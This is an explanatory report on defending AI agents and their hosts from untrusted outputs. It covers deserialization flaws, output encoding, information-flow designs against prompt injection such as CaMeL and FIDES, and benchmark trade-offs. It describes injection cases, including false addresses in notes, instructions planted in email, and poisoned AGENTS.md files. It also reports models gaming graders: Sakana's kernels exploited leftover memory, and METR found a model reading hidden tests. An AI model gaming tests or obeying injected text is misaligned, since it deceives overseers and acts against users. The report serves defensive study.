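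Another approach is to stop sharing the folder. In the set-up described in *Steerability via constraints* (2026), the agent can read the user's project but can't write to it, so it works on its own copy. At the end of the day, the user fetches the agent's commits (Git's records of changes). Fetching doesn't copy hooks or local Git settings, and the commits arrive on separate branches, so the user can review them before merging. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes Ark, a research prototype that also works on a temporary copy. Ark checks the syntax and structure of each proposed change and asks for the user's approval before applying it to the copy.

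Both designs still depend on someone reading the changes. NVIDIA warns that people who have to approve many actions may start approving them without looking. A malicious line in an ordinary build script can arrive through a commit or an approved change, and it will run when the user builds the project.

### Data turned back into program objects

Programs often serialize objects, converting them to text or bytes to save or send, and later deserialize that data to rebuild the objects. In some formats, the data specifies which kind of object to create, and creating certain objects has side effects, such as opening a file or contacting a server.

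LangChain, a framework for building applications with language models, marks its own saved objects with the key `lc`. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) records a critical flaw, rated 9.3 out of 10, in versions before 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. When LangChain saved ordinary data that contained an `lc` key, it did not escape the key (mark it as ordinary content), so it could later load the data as one of its own objects.

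According to Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*, the most common way to exploit this was through extra fields in a language model's response, which prompt injection can influence. The false objects could make LangChain retrieve secrets from environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys. They could also create other objects from approved packages, some of which had side effects.

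An application could be vulnerable even if it loaded only data that it had saved itself, because saving untrusted data doesn't make it trustworthy. Its developers might reasonably have trusted those files. RLBox wouldn't help, since a type like `tainted<int>` exists only in the program's source code and is lost when the program writes the number to a file.

LangChain's developers fixed the escaping and restricted the loading functions. By default, these functions now create only objects on a permitted list, don't read secrets from the environment, and reject a type of template that can run code. Correcting the escaping was enough to fix this bug, but the new defaults also limit the damage if someone finds another way to inject an object.

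The LangChain flaw concerned model responses, but a host can make the same mistake with results from a sandbox. Python's pickle format is especially risky because loading a pickle can call functions chosen by whoever wrote it, so harmful code may run before the host has an object to validate. GitLab's *CVE-2025-14931* (2025) describes a flaw of this type in smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building agents. The library's Remote Python Executor, which runs code outside the main program, didn't properly validate pickle data, so an attacker could run code without logging in.

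If a host loads a pickle from a sandbox, the code in the sandbox can run commands in the host, however well the sandbox protects memory. It is safer to return a format such as JSON, which can contain only text, numbers, true-or-false values, nulls, lists and named fields. Suppose an AI-written script adds up a shop's sales for June:

```
{"month": "June", "total": 4200}
```

The host can check that there are exactly two fields, that the month is the one it requested, and that the total is a number in a plausible range. Loading this data doesn't run any code. The total could still be wrong, and the host would have to compare it with the sales records to detect an error.

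### Text in web pages, queries and commands

Whether a piece of text is dangerous can depend on where it is used. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, part of a widely used list of security risks for language-model applications, covers applications that pass a model's output to another system without suitable checks. The output of code that a model wrote needs the same checks.

Suppose a sandboxed script finds a shop's best customer and returns the name O'Brien. The host pastes the name into a database query:

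```
SELECT total FROM orders WHERE customer = 'O'Brien'
```

The database reads the apostrophe in O'Brien as the end of the name and parses the rest as part of the query. This query fails, but an attacker could choose a "name" that ends in a working command. With a parameterized query, the host instead sends `WHERE customer = ?` and supplies the name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command.

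Removing apostrophes would be a poor repair, because it would misspell the customer's name and do nothing for other destinations. In a web page, the main danger is the character `<`, which can start a script. The right treatment depends on where the text is going:

| Destination | Danger | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The browser runs part of the text as a script | Encode special characters, for example `<` as `&lt;` |
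| Database | The text changes the query | Use parameterized queries |
| Shell | Part of the text runs as another command | Start the program directly and pass the text as one argument |
| File path | The path leads outside the intended folder | Work out the full path and check that it stays inside |

A host therefore has to encode text each time it uses it. Validating the text once isn't enough, although it is for a row number that the host only uses to index one buffer. OWASP also recommends a Content Security Policy, which tells the browser which scripts a page may run and so gives some protection if a programmer forgets to encode something.

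These repairs keep data from becoming code, so they don't help when the output is supposed to be code. OWASP gives the example of a chat feature that writes database queries for its users. If someone asks for a query that deletes every table, the model may produce a valid one, and there is no separate value to send as a parameter. The application could run such queries through a read-only database account limited to the tables the user is allowed to see. If a sandboxed script produces an interactive chart that needs JavaScript, the host could display it in an isolated frame with no access to the rest of the page.

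### Test results and scores

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system that used language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. The system tested each kernel, kept the ones that gave correct results, and used them as examples for the next attempts. The original report, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), claimed that some kernels ran at least 50 times faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

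Others tried and failed to verify the speedups. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. The company apologised and said it had made the tests more robust, in a statement quoted by Halfacree (2025) in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The newsletter Import AI (2025) compared this to a system marking its own homework.

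The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), shows how much such loopholes can distort a result. On 200 tasks from the KernelBench benchmark, the kernels were on average 3.13 times as fast as the standard versions. After the researchers excluded tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49. Some of the kernels that exploited loopholes had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster.

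Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a kernel that does nothing as a common way to cheat. This can work if the grader computes the correct answer first and then releases the memory holding it. The kernel may receive the same memory for its output, with the correct answer still in it. The grader then accepts the output and records a very fast time. Lefeuvre and colleagues' guidelines for preventing leaks include setting memory to zero before sharing it, which would also prevent this form of cheating.

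Clearing the memory fixes only that loophole. Code that runs in the same process as the grader may be able to change the expected answer, the comparison, the timer or the recorded score. Programmers could try to protect each of these separately, but it is simpler to keep the grader out of the code's reach:

1. The grader starts the code in a sandbox and gives it the test's input but not the expected answer.
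2. When the code finishes or runs out of time, the grader stops every process in the sandbox and copies the output into its own memory.
3. The grader compares the copy with an answer that was never in the sandbox.
4. The grader measures the time with a clock outside the sandbox and records the score where the sandbox can't write.

An ordinary unit test program usually loads the code it is testing into its own process, so the code could change the results before the program prints "200 tests passed". If the code is untrusted, that message is tainted too.

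A separate grader protects the score from tampering, but the test may still measure the wrong thing. KernelBench's maintainers also found models that were supposed to write new kernels but called existing library functions instead. The answers were correct, and the code didn't alter the grader's memory. Each KernelBench task used only one input configuration, so a kernel could pass without working on others. Sakana's newer benchmark varies the inputs and starting conditions. If a task has a result checker, the grader can generate new inputs each time without stored answers.

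Sakana also used language models as verifiers to look for faulty kernels before running them. The verifiers were 82% accurate for compilation errors, 80% for memory errors and 73% for numerical errors, but the researchers tuned each one on only 30 kernels. The verifiers may be accurate enough to save time by discarding bad candidates early, but they are too unreliable to replace the tests.

### One model, three scores

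METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a related problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. Its estimate for Sol depended heavily on how it scored attempts it classified as cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
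|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had seen in a public model with the same basic agent software. In some attempts, the model obtained information about hidden tests or found source code that gave the expected answer. It could do this without changing the grader, so the sandbox must keep the graded code from reading the grader's secrets as well as from changing the grader.

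METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest estimate. This is a reasonable rule for judging whether the model did the task as asked, but it may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Any cheating that METR missed would inflate the estimate. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

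A false score does further harm if developers use it to train a model, because training then reinforces whatever produced the score. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the AI company Poolside, reports that a model's score on a coding benchmark jumped by 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64%. Staff became suspicious because the model's results on other benchmarks hadn't improved in the same way, and they traced the jump to an exploit. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a similar comparison, with a separate set of realistic tasks to test whether an agent's higher scores reflect real improvement. Developers should make this comparison before using a score to select a model, and keep the separate tasks out of training.

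### Where the comparison with libraries weakens

The attacker model for sandboxed libraries works well for AI-written code, even when nobody is attacking. Sakana's system kept the highest-scoring kernels, including some that exploited the scoring code. A grader built to withstand a malicious programmer would have prevented much of this. The advice to copy data before checking it, and to avoid acting on the component's requests with the host's full authority, also applies to AI-written code.

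But a library has a fairly stable interface. Firefox's programmers could write a validator for libjpeg's row number and use it for years. An AI model may write a new program for every request, so sensible data from one program is little evidence that the next will return sensible data too. The host can set a strict output format in advance and reject everything else. This is easier than it was for libjpeg because there is no old interface to preserve. It works well for a sales total but less well for a request to fix a bug in a large project.

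In the bug-fixing case, the interface is often a whole file system. Narayan and colleagues could count the places where Firefox needed a validator, but nobody can do this for a project folder, because any program on the user's computer might open a file there, and a new editor extension can change which files are dangerous. Users also want the boundary to be convenient. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, tests, among other things, whether the agent notices when a file changes on the host, whether users can copy text out of the sandbox, and whether Git shows the same changes on both sides. Each of these features opens another channel or keeps an existing one open.

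Some of the files that cross this boundary contain instructions in plain English. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) classes README files, skill files, source code comments and AGENTS.md as untrusted sources of instructions for coding agents. An agent loads AGENTS.md automatically, so if one session writes a harmful instruction there, a later session with more access may follow it. A validator can't catch this by looking for special characters, so some researchers instead try to track where an agent's data came from.

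The biggest difference is that the output may itself be a program, unlike an image decoder's pixels. A coding agent's user usually wants to run the finished program, often outside the sandbox and with full rights. Checks like Ark's can confirm that a change is well formed, but not that it is harmless. Tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. NVIDIA's guidance explicitly leaves the user to deal with inaccurate or manipulated output.

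The hash check that protects some of the scripts zlib decompresses doesn't help here either, because when an AI model has just written a program, there is no correct version to compare it with.

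## Tracking untrusted values through AI agents

A host can record where an output came from and restrict its use, even when it has nothing to compare the output with. RLBox does this with C++ types. Several research groups have applied this idea to AI agents, mostly to defend against prompt injection.

Prompt injection occurs when a language model follows instructions contained in untrusted data. For example, an agent asked to summarise someone's latest emails may delete them all if one of the emails contains an instruction to do so. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recalls that he named the flaw after SQL injection, a database attack it resembles. In both cases, trusted instructions and untrusted text end up in the same string. Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection, but nobody knows a reliable equivalent for language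 models.

An agent that obeys the email is a confused deputy, because it uses the user's authority to delete the messages. A sandbox doesn't prevent this. If the sandbox lets the agent send email, an injected instruction can make it put private data into a plausible message, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent into two models. One can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but can't use tools.

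### CaMeL: write the program first, then check each call

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) presents CaMeL, which closes a gap in the two-model design. That design prevents an attacker from choosing the agent's actions, but the attacker can still supply false data for an action the user requested.

Willison describes their example. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. A planning model turns this request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

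```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Bob's email address", notes)
title = ask_quarantined_model("Document Bob wants", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes to give Bob's address as bob@evil.example.

1. The planning model writes the program from the user's request alone. It never reads the notes, so nothing in them can add a step to the program.
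2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the first line and labels the notes with their source and the people who may read them.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns bob@evil.example. It has no tools, so this false answer is the most an injection can achieve here.
4. The interpreter labels `address` as derived from the notes. It labels the document too, and let's say that only the user and bob@company.example may read it.
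5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their labels. The address came from the notes, and it belongs to nobody who may read the document. CaMeL therefore blocks the email or asks the user.

The false address is a valid email address, so a format check would have accepted it. If the notes had contained Bob's usual address and the user's policy trusted it, the agent would have sent the email without asking the user. But if Bob really had changed his address, the policy couldn't have distinguished his new address from the attacker's, and the user would have had to decide. The attacker could also change the document's title, instead of the address, to that of another document. If Bob is allowed to read that other document, a policy that checks only the recipient will let the agent send him the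 wrong one.

CaMeL's labels also cover some effects of branching. If a program sends an email only when a secret bank balance is high, CaMeL treats the email as dependent on the balance and blocks it. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that this tracking has a gap, because CaMeL updates a variable's label only when an assignment to that variable runs. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a program sets `rich` to true, then changes it to false if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the second assignment never runs, so `rich` stays true and carries no secret label. A later email that depends on `rich` then reveals that the balance is high.

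RLBox avoids such implicit flows by forbidding branches on tainted values. To exploit one in CaMeL, an attacker who doesn't control the user's request would have to get the planning model to write a program that contains it, so the gap is probably more a flaw in CaMeL's guarantee than an easy way to attack the system.

### FIDES: labels on the conversation

CaMeL's planning model has to write its program before it knows what the tools will return. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design whose planning model chooses one tool call at a time and can read results between calls. Any result it reads could contain an injection, so FIDES labels the whole conversation as well as individual values.

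Each label marks data as trusted or untrusted (integrity) and lists who may read it (confidentiality). When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. For example, if Ana, Ben and Cai may read one file, and Ben, Cai and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cai may read a summary of the two.

Costa and colleagues build their policies from two rules. The agent may take a consequential action, such as paying a bill, only if the decision to do so is trusted. It may send data to someone only if that person is allowed to read it. A policy can require either rule or both.

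Under the first rule, an agent that reads a single web page could do little afterwards, because the page would make its conversation untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results from the planning model. One of Costa and colleagues' examples is a request to check a Paris hotel's reviews and book a room if its rating is above 4:

1. The planning model calls the tool that fetches reviews. FIDES stores the result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.
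2. The planning model asks a quarantined model whether the rating is above 4. FIDES stores the answer in another variable.
3. The planning model opens the second variable and finds the value "true".
4. The planning model calls the tool that books the room.

The third step exposes the planning model to a value that an attacker may have influenced, but the value can only be true or false. FIDES can add a value's type to its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer and still reject untrusted text. Costa and colleagues rank types by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among three options at most about 1.6 bits. A text string has no such limit and could contain new instructions.

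A one-bit answer is too small to hold an instruction, but it can still be wrong. A malicious review could make the quarantined model answer "true" for a hotel rated 3, and the agent would book it. Ten yes-or-no answers together have 1,024 possible combinations, so a policy that accepts them one at a time may also need to limit how many the agent can use.

### Attacks blocked and tasks lost

Most evaluations of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, with injections hidden in the data the agent reads.

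With GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an undefended agent and 21 against FIDES without its policy checks. With the checks on, they counted none. AgentDojo's own scoring gave three successes in that last case, but it can count a call that the policy blocked as a success. The protection took a large toll on ordinary tasks, even with no attack under way:

| Tasks completed, no attack | GPT-4o, undefended | GPT-4o, FIDES | o1, undefended | o1, FIDES |
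|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 54.3% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 50% | 84% | 61% |

As Costa and colleagues report, FIDES completes more tasks than a basic agent under policy checks: 8% more with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. These checks block much of what the basic agent tries to do after it reads untrusted data.

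The losses come from the models' trouble working with hidden variables and from the policies themselves. With the policy checks off, FIDES averaged 61% with GPT-4o and 78% with o1, so most of GPT-4o's loss came from the hidden variables and most of o1's from the policies. Better models can reduce the loss from hidden variables, but they can't reduce the loss from policies that forbid what the user asked for. Many of the banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

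The attack results also depend on choices that would be hard to repeat outside a benchmark. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo injection used it, but nobody running a real agent has a list of the fields that attackers will use. Their email policy also allowed any message that the agent decided to send in a trusted conversation, wherever the address came from. That policy would have allowed an email to the false address in Bob's notes. FIDES can enforce a stricter rule that requires a trusted recipient. AgentDojo's attack didn't expose the difference because it is designed to make the agent call extra tools, not just to alter an argument in a call the user wanted.

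CaMeL's developers say that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Researchers with competing designs have since tested CaMeL and confirmed that it stops nearly all attacks, but they found that it completes far fewer ordinary tasks than their own systems. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59 and let 4 attacks through. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks.

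*MetaPermit* (2026) helps explain the low completion rates. With the model MiniMax-M2.7, CaMeL usually fetched the data and then stopped before doing what the user had asked. Much of its apparent protection came from runs in which both the attack and the user's task failed. Security results mean little without task success rates, because an agent that does nothing would also get a perfect security score.

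These reruns may understate CaMeL's performance, since the researchers who ran them had to adapt it and had their own systems to promote. The results also depend on small details of the set-up. CaMeL's planning model writes code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs to know the output's format in advance, and AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which describes a version for several cooperating agents, reports that the formats had to be added to get reasonable results. It describes adding them as a modest, one-time job and a necessary part of using CaMeL.

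Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success on the banking tasks. Their own agent, Randori, did about as well as CaMeL did without the checks, even though Randori's enforcement was always on. It also resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. They have proved in Lean that the label tracking in Randori's interpreter is sound. The proof covers programs that the model writes while the agent is running, but as with any such proof, someone still has to choose the right labels and policies.

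### Compared with tainted types

Of these systems, TACIT (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*) is the most similar to RLBox. The agent writes code in the Scala programming language, and the compiler checks it before it runs. Secret data has the type `Classified`, much as a number from libjpeg has the type `tainted<int>` in RLBox. The agent's code can transform the secret, for example by having an isolated language model summarise it, but only with functions that can't write files, contact a server or affect anything else outside. The result is also `Classified`.

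RLBox stops the host from acting on untrusted data without a check, while TACIT stops untrusted code from leaking secrets. A prompt injection can still influence how a TACIT agent uses its permissions. CaMeL and FIDES try to prevent both unchecked use of untrusted data and leaks, but they do so while the agent runs.

| | RLBox | TACIT | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the label attaches | A value's type in the host's source code | A value's type in the agent's code | Each value in the running program | Each value, each tool call and the conversation |
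| Branching on a labelled value | The compiler rejects it | Allowed inside a function with no outside effects | Allowed; tool calls in the branch depend on the condition's label | The planning model must read the value, which labels the conversation |
| What removes the label or permits the use | A validator, or a function marked as unsafe | A permission that the agent doesn't have | A policy or the user allows a particular call | A policy accepts a trusted decision or a narrow type |

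An RLBox validator removes the taint permanently, whereas CaMeL and FIDES check at each tool call whether the data may be used. Checking each call suits text better, because the same email address may be harmless in a summary and dangerous as the recipient of a bank statement. It also requires someone to write a policy for every tool that can do harm.

### Text that has no validator

Firefox can check a row number by comparing it with the height of the picture. The closest equivalent for a payment is checking the payee against an approved list, which *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The list blocked payments to an attacker whose account resembled a real payee's. But success on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80% with both models tested, because the list also blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. The test was small, with 20 task-attack pairs per condition,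 but most people sometimes need to pay someone new.

A list can also allow the wrong action. *Agent-Sentry* describes an address in AgentDojo, lily.white@gmail.com, that the user wants to email in some tasks. In others, the user only wants to delete a calendar event, but an attacker injects an instruction to email that address. The address is the same each time, so the decision to send has to depend on what the user asked for. CaMeL's fixed program helps because an injection can't add an email to a plan for deleting an event.

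With free text, there may not even be a list to consult. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that summarises three emails and sends the summary to a colleague. One of the emails could tell the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The agent would still send a message to the right person with nothing secret in it, which would satisfy the policy. A stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted, but any summary of untrusted emails is untrusted, so the agent could never do the task.

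One AgentDojo injection tells the agent to recommend that the user visit a particular place. Costa and colleagues don't count this as a successful attack under their definition because it doesn't change the agent's actions or leak anything, but it could still mislead a traveller who relies on the recommendation. They suggest showing the user that such text comes from an untrusted source, or blocking it. With a warning, the user would still have to judge whether the advice is good, as with any other result that is safe to read but may be wrong.

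Tasks that ask the agent to follow instructions in a document are harder still. If a user says "pay the bill in this file", the file is supposed to determine the payee and the amount. A policy can set a maximum amount or require a known payee. Beyond that, someone has to check whether the bill is genuine.

### Approvals, policies and computing costs

Willison was already worried about careless approvals in 2023. CaMeL's developers share this concern and add that users have to write and maintain its policies. Willison likes CaMeL but is nervous about having users do this, since he has trouble with such policies himself despite two decades of work in application security.

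Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, who include several of FIDES's developers, argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that labels reduce the number of approvals an agent needs, and that the usual comparison exaggerates how many tasks are lost by using them. An undefended agent in a benchmark takes every action without asking, but products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before consequential actions. They therefore counted the approvals each design needed on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent without labels needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed, compared with about 19 for FIDES. When no approvals were allowed, the agent without labels completed 24% of the tasks and FIDES completed 50%.

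This is a good reply for products that ask for approval, but it is weaker for an agent whose user has turned off approval requests, because that user loses the tasks that FIDES blocks.

Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, reduces the number of questions further by telling the planning model about the labels and policies, so the model can avoid opening untrusted data unnecessarily. With no approvals allowed, Prudentia completed 59% of the tasks with o3-mini. With o4-mini, it needed about 19 approvals, compared with 37 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks.

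Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which relabels it as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items that each require a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But a user who overlooks a malicious line in the email has then approved whatever the agent does because of it, whereas separate approvals would have shown the user each action.

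On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use web browsers, Prudentia blocked every attack without asking for any approvals. The tasks were to comment on a post or vote for it, and the agent could do either without reading the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user would approve legitimate requests and stop malicious ones, so they measured how often an agent would ask for approval but did not test how well people would judge the requests.

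CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a program may do a long analysis and then fail at the last step because nobody gave a required approval. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the program into a simplified model and checks every path through it before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the system shows it to the planning model, which can try to repair the program. Checking the program in advance also allows rules about a whole task, such as requiring the agent to close every incident ticket it opens. Because the translation simplifies loops, the check sometimes rejects a safe program.

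The designs also differ in how much text the models have to process. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its CaMeL-style agent used extra tokens (the units of text that models read and write) equal to 1.88 times the undefended agent's total. Its FIDES-style agent used an extra 29.6 times that total, because it sent the whole history to the planning model again at every step. Costa and colleagues say they haven't optimised FIDES for efficiency and suggest combining several questions to the quarantined model into one.

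An attacker may also be able to influence the contents of the approval request. In Prudentia, the label checks determine when the user is asked for approval, and an injection can't suppress the request. But the request may have to include a name, an address or a passage from the untrusted data so that the user knows what they are approving. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these requests to future work, but suggest showing the data's labels and origin, which the attacker can't change.
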